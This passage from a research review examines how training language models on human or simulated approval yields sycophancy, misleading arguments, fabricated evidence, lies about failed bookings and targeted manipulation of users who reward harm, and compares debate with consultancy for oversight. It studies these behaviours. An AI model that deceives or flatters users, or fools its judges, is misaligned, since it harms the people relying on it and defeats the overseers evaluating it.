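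The two groups also disagree about the word "unintended". Wen and colleagues reply that they never prompted, fine-tuned or explicitly rewarded the policy to deceive people. They describe the reward's flaws as part of the design of a *model organism*, a model that researchers build to exhibit a problem they want to study. They describe the experiment fairly, but they retreat from their paper's claim to study behaviour that emerges from "standard, innocuous practices". In their reply, they also call intentionality a spectrum and accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

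### Which claims survive

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the training run with the task-specific reward model or the programming run. Each of their runs took eight A100 GPUs for about three days, on a small academic budget. They expect the task-specific run to have the same problems, since its reward model also lacked the story. They do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they accept that this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

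The human measurements on QuALITY remain almost entirely valid, because a training bug changes the explanation for a policy's behaviour but not how people responded to its answers. After training, evaluators accepted many more of the matched wrong answers, even though they had the passage and the policy had learned its arguments against a reward model that did not have it. This is fairly strong evidence that arguments optimized for an evaluator that cannot check them can also mislead people who can check them a little. But the evidence comes from one small base model, and the critics' ablation gives some reason to doubt that the effect would occur as readily with another.

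Wen and colleagues attributed the effect to the policy exploiting human weaknesses that the reward model had inherited. This may explain part of the effect, but even a reward model with perfect judgement would have had to go by how an argument sounded if it couldn't see the story. The trained policy was also closer to bluffing than to lying, since it could not determine which option was right for most questions.

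The claim that the effect emerges from a standard RLHF pipeline does not hold for QuALITY, because developers who want a model to answer questions about a document would normally let it read the document. The finding that training barely improved correctness does not hold in general for RLHF on this task, because the repaired run improved correctness by 23 points. Chandna and colleagues think the missing information inflated the reported effects, which seems likely, but nobody has measured by how much. The increases of about 24 points in the false positive rate should not serve as estimates for ordinary training.

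The critique damages the programming result least, because its policy could read most problems in full and its reward tested something real, but this result was already the weakest statistically. It moderately supports the narrower claim that training against a shallow check produces errors that get past people who check in the same shallow way.

Neither group tested a policy that has the full story against an evaluator that does not. In the 2024 runs, the policy and the evaluator both lacked most or all of the story, and in the repaired run both had all of it. A policy that sees more of the story than its evaluator could learn to answer correctly, but it could also learn to choose real passages that support a wrong answer, and these experiments don't show which it would do.

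## Training on the reactions of users and audiences

The evaluators in the 2024 experiment earned more for correct verdicts, but a ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up has no such incentive. Nobody has asked the user to check anything, and the response often concerns the user's own plans, beliefs or feelings, so the click may record only whether the user liked the answer. Purchases, votes and "likes" are similar. In each case, the policy is influencing the same person who scores it.

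Training on user reactions can penalize correctness when the truth is unwelcome, because users may approve correct answers less often than incorrect ones, making TPR minus FPR negative. Suppose an assistant fails to book a flight, and users give a thumbs-up to 20% of honest reports of the failure and 80% of false confirmations. An honest report then earns 0.6 fewer thumbs-ups on average than a false confirmation.

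Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a policy usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. A conversation with a user, however, contains cues about that person, so the policy can learn tricks that work on similar people. Companies still have reasons to train on user feedback, which is free to collect and can make their products more popular.

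Persuasion is *unintended* in some studies of users and audiences, including the 2024 experiment, and *intended* in others, where researchers instruct or reward the policy to change someone's mind. When persuasion is intended, researchers usually assign the conclusion in advance, so the policy cannot gain approval by switching to the right answer. These experiments can therefore show how persuasion affects the accuracy of the supporting claims, but not whether the policy would have learned to reach correct conclusions if none had been assigned.

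### Sycophancy

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy, which they define broadly as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answer and asked whether it was sure. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

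Developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in the preference data. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset, on 23 features such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and estimated how each feature changed the chance that a rater preferred a response. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed the chance by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

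*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines hh-rlhf and two other datasets and narrows this explanation. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The pressure to agree also varied with the topic and how annotators worked. Human preferences therefore reward unjustified agreement only in some cases.

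Sharma and colleagues also tested whether convincing but wrong replies could outscore corrections. They collected 266 misconceptions and generated sycophantic replies, which agreed with the user, using best-of-N sampling (N = 4,096) to select convincing ones. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these replies above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These raters were crowd-workers without internet access and were not the users who held the misconceptions, so the experiment doesn't measure how people respond to having their own mistakes confirmed.

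Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to write sycophantic replies and used the reward model to pick the best of 4,096. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected replies were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when an oracle picked them. But averaged over all the misconceptions, selection with the reward model made the replies more truthful. Some kinds of sycophancy also increased unintentionally during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, though the model was already sycophantic beforehand. These results are stronger evidence that the reward is flawed than that training generally makes sycophancy worse.

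### Learning which users to mislead

Williams and colleagues trained policies directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by language models. In each round, the policy replied to these simulated users, they rated the conversations, and an algorithm called KTO updated the policy. KTO learns from single replies labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need the paired comparisons used in standard RLHF. The main policy was Llama 3 8B, which its developer had already trained to be safe, and nobody instructed it to manipulate users.

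Within a few rounds, the policy learned harmful behaviour in all four settings. As a therapy chatbot, it encouraged substance abuse and violence when users asked it to approve of harmful behaviour. When users wanted advice about a risky choice, it left out the risks. It agreed with extreme political views when users raised political questions, and it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded when users could not see the error.

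Before training, the model almost never behaved this way outside the advice setting, but ordinary random variation in its replies produced enough harmful ones for training to reinforce. Problematic behaviour also increased in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy experiment with only some users rewarding harmful replies. Even when those users made up 2% of the population, the policy learned to recognize them from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. Its scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from before training. A change this narrow is hard to see in an average. If the false positive rate rises only among 2% of users, and all users ask equally often, the overall rate can rise by at most 2 percentage points.

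Two remedies were only partly effective. Adding safety examples barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful often helped more. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the policy from lying about failed bookings, but the policy learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

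These results depend on how realistic the simulated users are. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems and prompted the simulated users to reward harmful replies. They concede that the feedback in the advice setting was unrealistic. They measured behaviour separately from approval, using records of what happened in the simulation and GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The experiment is good evidence that models can learn through training to find and exploit users who reward bad answers, but it doesn't show how many real users reward such answers.

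### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

One case involving real users is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

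The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward during training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI used the same kind of user approval to train the model and to help decide whether to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users.

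This is strong evidence that users in a trial can approve of a model that its developer soon regards as a mistake. It is much weaker evidence about the cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it published no experiment that separated the effects of these changes. OpenAI also gave no figures for correctness. The persuasion was clearly unintended, since OpenAI's guidelines for the model discouraged sycophancy.

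In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawal, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help when users later discover that an answer was bad, but users who never discover the mistake may stay satisfied. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy before release, and to block a release over such problems even when user trials look good. These measures address that weakness more directly because they don't rely on users' approval.

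### Persuading real people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion and factual accuracy separately. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK reported their views on a political issue at the start and end. Most talked to a language model instructed to move them toward an assigned position, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. GPT-4o with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample of messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

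Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's view. At each turn, they generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. In two open Llama 3.1 models, this selection raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Fine-tuning the same models on about 9,000 persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points but did not significantly increase persuasion.

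The extra falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, its inaccurate claims increased by 2.51 points, but it became no more persuasive. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, but once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, the number of false ones had no detectable benefit. A model that makes more claims may run out of well-supported ones. The reward model increased the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation in the Llama models. Across the prompts the researchers tested, each additional claim was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.30 points. At that rate, the added claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain, so the selected replies probably differed in other ways too.

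Persuasiveness and accuracy can increase together. Among models that Hackenburg and colleagues had trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. But when they compared two versions of GPT-4o that are thought to be the same size, the March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI did not disclose how it had changed the training between the two versions, so the comparison does not identify which change was responsible.

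The results measure the accuracy of supporting claims, because political positions can't be scored as correct or incorrect. They show that selecting for real people's reactions can reduce accuracy, but the reward model reduced it by only about 2 claims in 100. The reward model had less effect on the closed models, with no gain in persuasion in one experiment and a gain of 0.80 points in another.

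### Simulated shoppers and voters

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters, chose between two messages at a time. El and Zou then trained each model to imitate the messages that most of the characters had chosen, and in one version also to predict the characters' comments. The instructions asked for compelling messages that stayed faithful to the source, so El and Zou intended the models to persuade without misinforming.

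The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. The run with the 6.3-point gain in win rate had a 5.7% rise in deception. The election figures also combine one model's gain in votes with another's rise in disinformation. The table below gives matching results for the version that also learned from the characters' comments. A win rate of 50% means the audience liked the trained and original models equally.

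| Task and model | Win rate above 50% | Messages flagged as misleading or unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 points | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 points | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 points | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 points | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 points | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 points | 7.78% → 5.53% |

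Several large percentage increases started from very low rates. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing was about three more pitches out of 1,024. Qwen's flagged social media posts increased much more, from 17 to 49 out of 1,024. Llama's posts became more popular while fewer of them contained unsupported figures, so gaining popularity did not always require less accuracy.

The accuracy check was independent of the audience but narrow. For elections and social media, GPT-4o flagged messages that introduced numbers missing from the source, so it could flag a true number and miss a false claim without numbers. El and Zou also repeated the training with an audience described only by traits such as age and income. On average, deceptive marketing still increased, disinformation in the elections task did not change, and disinformation on social media increased by 9.2%, compared with 71.1% with the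 original audience.

El and Zou also asked people to choose between product descriptions written by Llama before and after training. Participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), which is close to the simulated result. The reported p-value overstates the certainty because the choices came from 38 people and 49 pairs of descriptions, so the choices were not fully independent. Participants judged which description made them more likely to buy the product and did not check whether the descriptions were true.

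### Fabrication before a simulated juror

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (posted October 2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues trained policies to act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, and the policy had three turns to persuade a simulated juror to convict. Its reward was almost entirely the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction. Persuasion was therefore the explicit goal, and the policy had to argue for conviction whether or not the defendant was guilty.

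Before training, Qwen3 4B raised the belief of a juror who began at 10% by an average of 49 percentage points, and Qwen3 8B raised it by 37. After training, both raised it by 86. The trained models also fabricated more than six claims per case, up from about one. They distorted real evidence more often and used more coercive language, such as urging the juror to change their belief. They also fabricated more in two tasks they had not trained on, selling a house viewing and giving nutrition advice.

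In this experiment, arguments with false information tended to produce larger changes in belief, even after Wei and colleagues adjusted for how easy each case was. Real people in the political experiments showed no such preference for false claims. The tasks were very different, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about using simulated evaluators to estimate how much people reward falsehoods. Logical arguments were also associated with larger changes in belief, so the policy could earn reward without misconduct, although nothing in the reward discouraged it.

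Some of the fabrications were not deliberate lies. When Wei and colleagues asked the policies whether fabricated claims were true, later versions were worse than earlier ones at recognizing the same fabrications. Extra training made the policies almost perfect at spotting them, yet they used about as many misaligned strategies as before. The policies may have made some false claims because they couldn't recognize them as false, but teaching them to do so did not remove the incentive to persuade by any available means.

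Telling the policies which strategies were acceptable, or first training them on examples of honest persuasion, reduced misconduct at the start. Much of the benefit disappeared as training continued to reward only the change in belief. The most effective remedy combined both methods with a penalty of 0.3 for each type of misaligned strategy used in a case. A policy could gain at most 0.9 by persuading the sceptical juror, so using three types could cancel the entire reward. With examples from GPT-5.4-mini, the combination reduced the number of misaligned strategies per case by 72.1% for the smaller policy and 60.5% for the larger one. The change in the juror's belief still grew during training, by 31.0% and 48.5% respectively, compared with roughly 76% and 132% under the original reward and prompt.

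This remedy is harder to apply to ordinary user feedback, which has no complete list of permitted evidence and where fabrications are harder to identify. The measured reduction may also overstate the real one, because the same language model played the juror, identified misconduct for the penalty and counted it afterwards. A policy could have improved its score partly by learning to write misleading arguments that this model did not flag. Even by the model's own count, the penalties reduced coercion more than they reduced fabrication and other distortions of the evidence.

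## Selecting arguments for persuasiveness, with one advocate and with two

The prosecutors in the Old Bailey experiment had no defence lawyer to object when they invented evidence. Their setup was a version of *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, before a judge who knows less than it does. In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers before such a judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The method depends on it being harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one.

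In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that selecting arguments for persuasiveness made judges less accurate when they heard one advocate and more accurate when they heard two. The researchers assigned the answers, half of them wrong, so selection could change only how often the judge, who is the evaluator here, accepted right and wrong answers.

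### Hidden stories and verified quotations

The questions came from QuALITY, which Wen and colleagues also used. Each was about a science-fiction story and offered two answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The stories had a median length of about 7,000 tokens, and only the advocates could read them. A quotation tool marked a quoted passage as verified only if it matched the story exactly, and judges were instructed to trust only verified quotations.

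Both protocols ran for three rounds. Debaters wrote at the same time, so they could answer only what their opponent had written in earlier rounds. A consultant answered questions from the judge or from a model standing in for the judge. Consultants were limited to 300 words per round and each debater to 150, so judges had the same amount to read under either protocol. The limits were necessary because GPT-4-Turbo, the main model judge, favoured longer arguments even when they were worse.

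Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness without using the true answers. A debater's *win rate* is how often the judge picks its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping sides, and the researchers averaged the results. They then fitted an *Elo rating*, the system used to rank chess players, so that the ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$ of two debaters predicted the first debater's average win rate:

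$$\bar{\omega}_1 = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points predicts winning 64% of debates, and a lead of 200 points predicts 76%.

Only afterwards did Khan and colleagues use the true answers, to split each debater's rating into $E^C$, for arguing the correct side, and $E^I$, for arguing the incorrect side. When a model debates a copy of itself, the same formula predicts the judge's accuracy:

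$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E^C - E^I)/400}}$$

Accuracy therefore depends on the difference between the two ratings. If both rise by 100 points, it doesn't change.

The researchers produced advocates of different strengths using best-of-N with up to 32 samples. A second copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the story either, scored each version of an argument by how likely the judge was to favour it. In *critique and refinement*, another model wrote several criticisms of a draft, the scoring model chose the most helpful, and the advocate revised the draft. Best-of-N increased persuasiveness more, but its benefit levelled off at around 16 samples. Applying these methods to four base models produced 20 debaters for the tournament.

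### Opposite effects on accuracy

In debate, advocates were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. When each debater argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, judges were more accurate if the debaters had higher ratings. In consultancy, selecting for persuasiveness made advocates for wrong answers more persuasive relative to advocates for right ones, and judges' accuracy fell as the consultants' win rate rose.

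With both protocols using GPT-4-Turbo advocates and best-of-16, judges reached these accuracies:

| Judge | No advocate | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, while the model judge that couldn't was right 54% of the time. Because half the consultants' answers were right, 54% means the judge was only 8 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. For human judges, the difference was 56 points.

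A debater's base model was the best predictor of its persuasiveness. Part of the trend across the 20 debaters may therefore reflect differences in ability, since a model that understands the story better can find better evidence for the right answer. But accuracy in debate also rose with N when the base model stayed the same, which is better evidence that selection itself helped. The trend was also positive for two other model judges, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, although the arguments were not selected to persuade them.

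The evidence that selection helps people is much weaker. Khan and colleagues ran a series of experiments with human judges and GPT-4 debaters. Accuracy in the debates with fixed transcripts stayed between 86% and 92%, including in the first experiment, which used no selection. Prompts and questions changed between experiments, which could hide a modest benefit, but the 88% in the table is not evidence of one. Human judges did worse when weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, argued both sides, but that comparison changes the debaters' ability as well as the amount of selection. Human judges' results were also very similar for the two weaker models, even though the models were 139 Elo points apart with model judges, so the ratings are a poor guide to what persuades people.

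### Why a second advocate reverses the effect

Suppose half the consultants argue for right answers and half for wrong ones, and a judge accepts 85% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones. The consultants win 65% of the time, and the judge is 70% accurate. If selecting arguments for persuasiveness raises the two acceptance rates to 90% and 65%, the consultants' win rate rises to 77.5% and the judge's accuracy falls to 62.5%. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable at high win rates. A judge who accepts 80% of all answers must accept at least 60% of the wrong ones, so the judge's accuracy cannot exceed 70%.

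In a debate, the judge has to reject one answer to accept the other, so copies of the same model win 50% of their debates on average, however persuasive they become. A confident tone that works equally well for both answers has no net effect. Debate therefore removes the general increase in approval that selection can produce in consultancy, but it doesn't ensure that the right answer gains. A method that helped the wrong side more would make debate less accurate too.

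Khan and colleagues suggest that consultants arguing for the wrong answer had more room to improve. RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers, but they defended incorrect ones badly and sometimes conceded. Best-of-N can discard the concessions and other weak attempts. Consistent with this, the scoring model's ratings varied much more among arguments for the wrong answer than among arguments for the right one.

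The wrong debater had the same room to improve, but its opponent could quote whatever it left out. The human judges' mistakes fit this explanation. In 74% of the consultancies they misjudged, the judge failed to get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. The most common problem in the debates they misjudged, found in 67% of them, was that the debater with the right answer chose its quotations poorly. Selection may correct some of this, since debaters improved by best-of-N used more verified quotations. If real evidence persuades judges, selecting for persuasiveness will partly favor well-supported arguments.

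That explanation depends on judges being able to tell real evidence from invented evidence. Accuracy fell under both protocols when the researchers removed the quotations and left only the arguments, but rose well above its usual level when they kept only the quotations. The researchers acknowledge that without verification, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which it was right. They compared these conditions using only best-of-16, so it is unclear whether more selection would still improve accuracy without verified quotations.

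Best-of-16 is also a mild form of optimization. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, proposed judging a debate design by whether its most persuasive answer is accurate. By that standard, a rising trend over the first few dozen samples is encouraging but not decisive, because the most persuasive argument available could still be a misleading one that neither model would produce in 32 attempts. Their mathematical model of debate includes incentives to confuse the judge and to stall to avoid defeat, either of which could favour such an argument.

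### Why consultancy assigns the wrong side half the time

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. In both, one person evaluates a possibly unreliable expert who has no opponent. RLHF may unintentionally teach a model to defend errors, whereas consultancy makes the model do so by assigning it the wrong answer half the time. This split also gives judges the same starting odds as in a debate between one right and one wrong answer, so consultancy and debate can be compared fairly.

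The even split has a large effect on the accuracy figures. A deployed model may be right far more than half the time, and its judge's accuracy would then be

$$\text{accuracy} = c \times \text{TPR} + (1 - c)(1 - \text{FPR})$$

where $c$ is the model's correctness. Take the earlier example, in which selection raised the true positive rate from 85% to 90% and the false positive rate from 45% to 65%. With an even split, accuracy fell from 70% to 62.5%. If the model were right 90% of the time, accuracy would *rise* from 82% to 84.5%, even though the judge would now accept 6.5 wrong answers per 100 instead of 4.5. The fall in accuracy that Khan and colleagues measured shows that wrong answers became harder to distinguish from right ones. It should not be read as a forecast that people will make more mistakes overall when they consult a more persuasive chatbot.

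In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, so it is not forced to be dishonest. This is closer to how people use AI systems, but if the consultant usually chooses correctly, there is less evidence about what happens when it is wrong.

### Skilled human advocates

Michael and colleagues also compared debate with consultancy on QuALITY, mainly using members of the New York University debate team as advocates. The human judges could not read the story but could see certified quotations from it, and they decided when to end each session. They were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued instead, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two.

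Much of the contrast comes from how well the advocates defended wrong answers. Human consultants defending a wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 13% of the time. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer (87%) than a right one (74%), possibly because they noticed its unconvincing lies. GPT-4 also repeated quotations and rarely addressed its opponent's points, so it gained little from debate.

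This fits Khan and colleagues' finding a few months later that more skilled advocates made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. The support is only suggestive, because judges' accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount between human and AI advocates, and people differ from GPT-4 in many ways besides persuasiveness.

Most of these sessions were also inefficient, which accuracy alone doesn't show. The researchers scored judges on the probability they gave to the right answer, with a small penalty for every extra round. On average, judges scored better in human debates than they would have by stating 50% at the start, but worse in human consultancies, GPT-4 consultancies and GPT-4 debates.

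### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges in the QuALITY experiments began with no strong view about the story, but people usually have strong views about public controversies. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o argued about 121 fact-checked claims, either as one consultant or as two debaters, with reference sources to cite. Judges gave a verdict before and after the arguments.

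Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views accounted for most of the difference between the protocols. Debate raised their accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, and consultancy lowered it from 63.4% to about 56%. Sceptical judges improved under both protocols, and debate's 4.7-point advantage among them was not statistically significant.

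The consultancy results can be regrouped by whether the consultant was right:

| Consultant's position | Judges who agreed before | Judges who agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Right (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong (230 sessions) | 39% | 63% |

Judges knew enough to favour the truth beforehand, but a consultant arguing for the right answer increased their agreement with it by 22 points, and one arguing for a wrong answer increased their agreement with that answer by about 23. Nobody had selected GPT-4o's arguments for persuasiveness, so even an ordinary model can persuade judges of right and wrong answers alike, and selection would then increase this effect. Letting GPT-4o cite sources did not prevent it, presumably because the model could cite them selectively.

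Later results raise doubts about whether model judges benefit from debate in the same way. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares judges' answers before and after a debate, to separate what they learned from what they already knew. Human judges corrected their answers, but the results for weaker models were mixed. In one analysis, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40% after debate (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = 0.068). The fall could be due to chance, but these results don't justify assuming that an opponent will help any particular model judge.

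### Debaters' own beliefs

Khan and colleagues' debaters had all gone through RLHF, which tends to make models more honest. The researchers left open whether debate would work with models willing and able to deceive. Arguing for the right answer might be an advantage because the evidence supports it, in which case the advantage could persist with dishonest debaters, or because the models are bad at defending what they don't believe.

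Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether models argue more persuasively for views they hold, using 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion with no agreed answer. They first identified which side each of four models consistently favoured. The models then argued both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, and all four were more persuasive when defending the side they favoured. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without being told which side the model favoured, it usually rated the arguments against that side as clearer and more relevant.

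Carro and colleagues interpret the difference in persuasiveness as evidence that convincing lies are hard to tell. The difference could also arise because the judge shared the debaters' opinions. In debates where both sides wrote simultaneously, the judge chose the same side of a given question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever models were arguing. If models trained in similar ways tend to hold similar views, a debater defending its own view would often be defending the judge's view too. Debate would then favour the views that models share, including mistaken ones.

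The models also adapted their positions to the audience. When Carro and colleagues described a judge likely to disagree with them and then let them choose a side, the models often switched to the judge's side. They rarely switched without such a description. The effect appeared in both debate and consultancy, so the prospect of facing an opponent did not stop models from choosing the position they expected the judge to favor.

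### Judges who can see the whole problem

Part of debate's advantage on QuALITY comes from revealing passages the judge cannot otherwise read. On a programming or mathematics problem, the judge may have all the information and still lack the skill to use it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate outperformed consultancy on every task when the researchers randomly assigned the answer the consultant had to argue for.

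Consultancy is easy to beat under random assignment, because the judge's only adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. Debate can also be compared with a weak judge answering alone, and its benefits were mixed when the judge had all the information. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes those benefits as weak or absent, and identifies a condition that may determine when debate helps.

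In that study, one model wrote a solution to a programming or visual logic problem and argued for it. A critic then said whether it agreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. Neither the model nor the critic was assigned a wrong answer to defend. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the judge heard only from the model that wrote the solution. The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong solutions.

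Adding the critic improved macro-F1 in three of five model pairings. The gains were 14.0 and 15.7 points on the logic problems and 14.0 points on programming, although a simpler prompt for the judge cut the programming gain to 7.3. In the other two pairings, the critic had no detectable effect. In the three successful pairings, the false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while judges rejected right solutions about as often as before. The gains therefore didn't come just from making judges more negative, which could also raise macro-F1 because the metric penalizes a judge that approves almost everything.

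In all three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge usually checked the critic's claims. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. For gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts that involved checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. The researchers found this pattern after comparing only five pairings, and the successful ones also used the most capable models, so the pattern is a plausible hypothesis that needs testing on new models.

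Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. Similarly, Khan and colleagues found that model judges on QuALITY were most accurate after one or two rounds, and that GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly worse after that. Long arguments may be especially hard for weak judges to follow. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a protocol in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. This protocol was 6.3% better than debate on average with the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger judges. The comparison used only one pair of advising models.

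### Selection when the policy writes its own answer

Selection cannot change how often a policy is right when researchers assign the answers. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, applied best-of-N to solutions the policy wrote itself, so that selection could change its accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated the probability that each solution was correct after reading a critique.

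With a fixed pool of solutions, the effect of best-of-N can be calculated without drawing new samples. If the judge's scores rank N solutions from 1 (worst) to N (best), and the policy draws $n$ of them with replacement, it submits the solution ranked $r$ with probability

$$P(r) = \left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

In a pool of 50, drawing 10 raises the chance of submitting the judge's favourite from 2% to 18%. The critic can use the same method in reverse, favouring critiques that lower the judge's score. In the limit of unlimited selection on both sides, the policy submits the solution $a$ that survives its most damaging critique $c$, where $J$ is the judge's score:

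$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_c J(a, c)$$

Whether persuasiveness outpaced correctness depended on the task, even with the same policy and the same judge. On ten programming problems, selecting against the judge alone raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of correct solutions. On visual logic puzzles, the same kind of selection raised correctness by about 20 points.

Adding a critic reversed the damage on the programming problems, lowering the judge's approval and raising correctness. A rebuttal from the policy raised correctness further on the programming problems and logic puzzles, but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. Some of these gains might have come from the extra text rather than the opposition, so the researchers tested the policy with a larger budget for thinking before it answered. Debate still did better than extra thinking on programming and logic, but worse on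 proofs.

Selecting the critic's most damaging critiques had no measurable effect beyond that of adding an ordinary critic. A stronger critic might still help, because the experiment covered only 28 problems and its estimates became noisier as selection increased. The researchers had also turned off Claude's hidden reasoning to save money, so critics often proposed several imaginary flaws before finding a real one, which gave the judge a reason to distrust them.

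Best-of-N selects an argument for each problem separately. Reinforcement learning can instead teach a policy a trick that fools the judge on many problems, and the policy may then use it on problems where it would never have done so before training.

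## Training against a language-model judge

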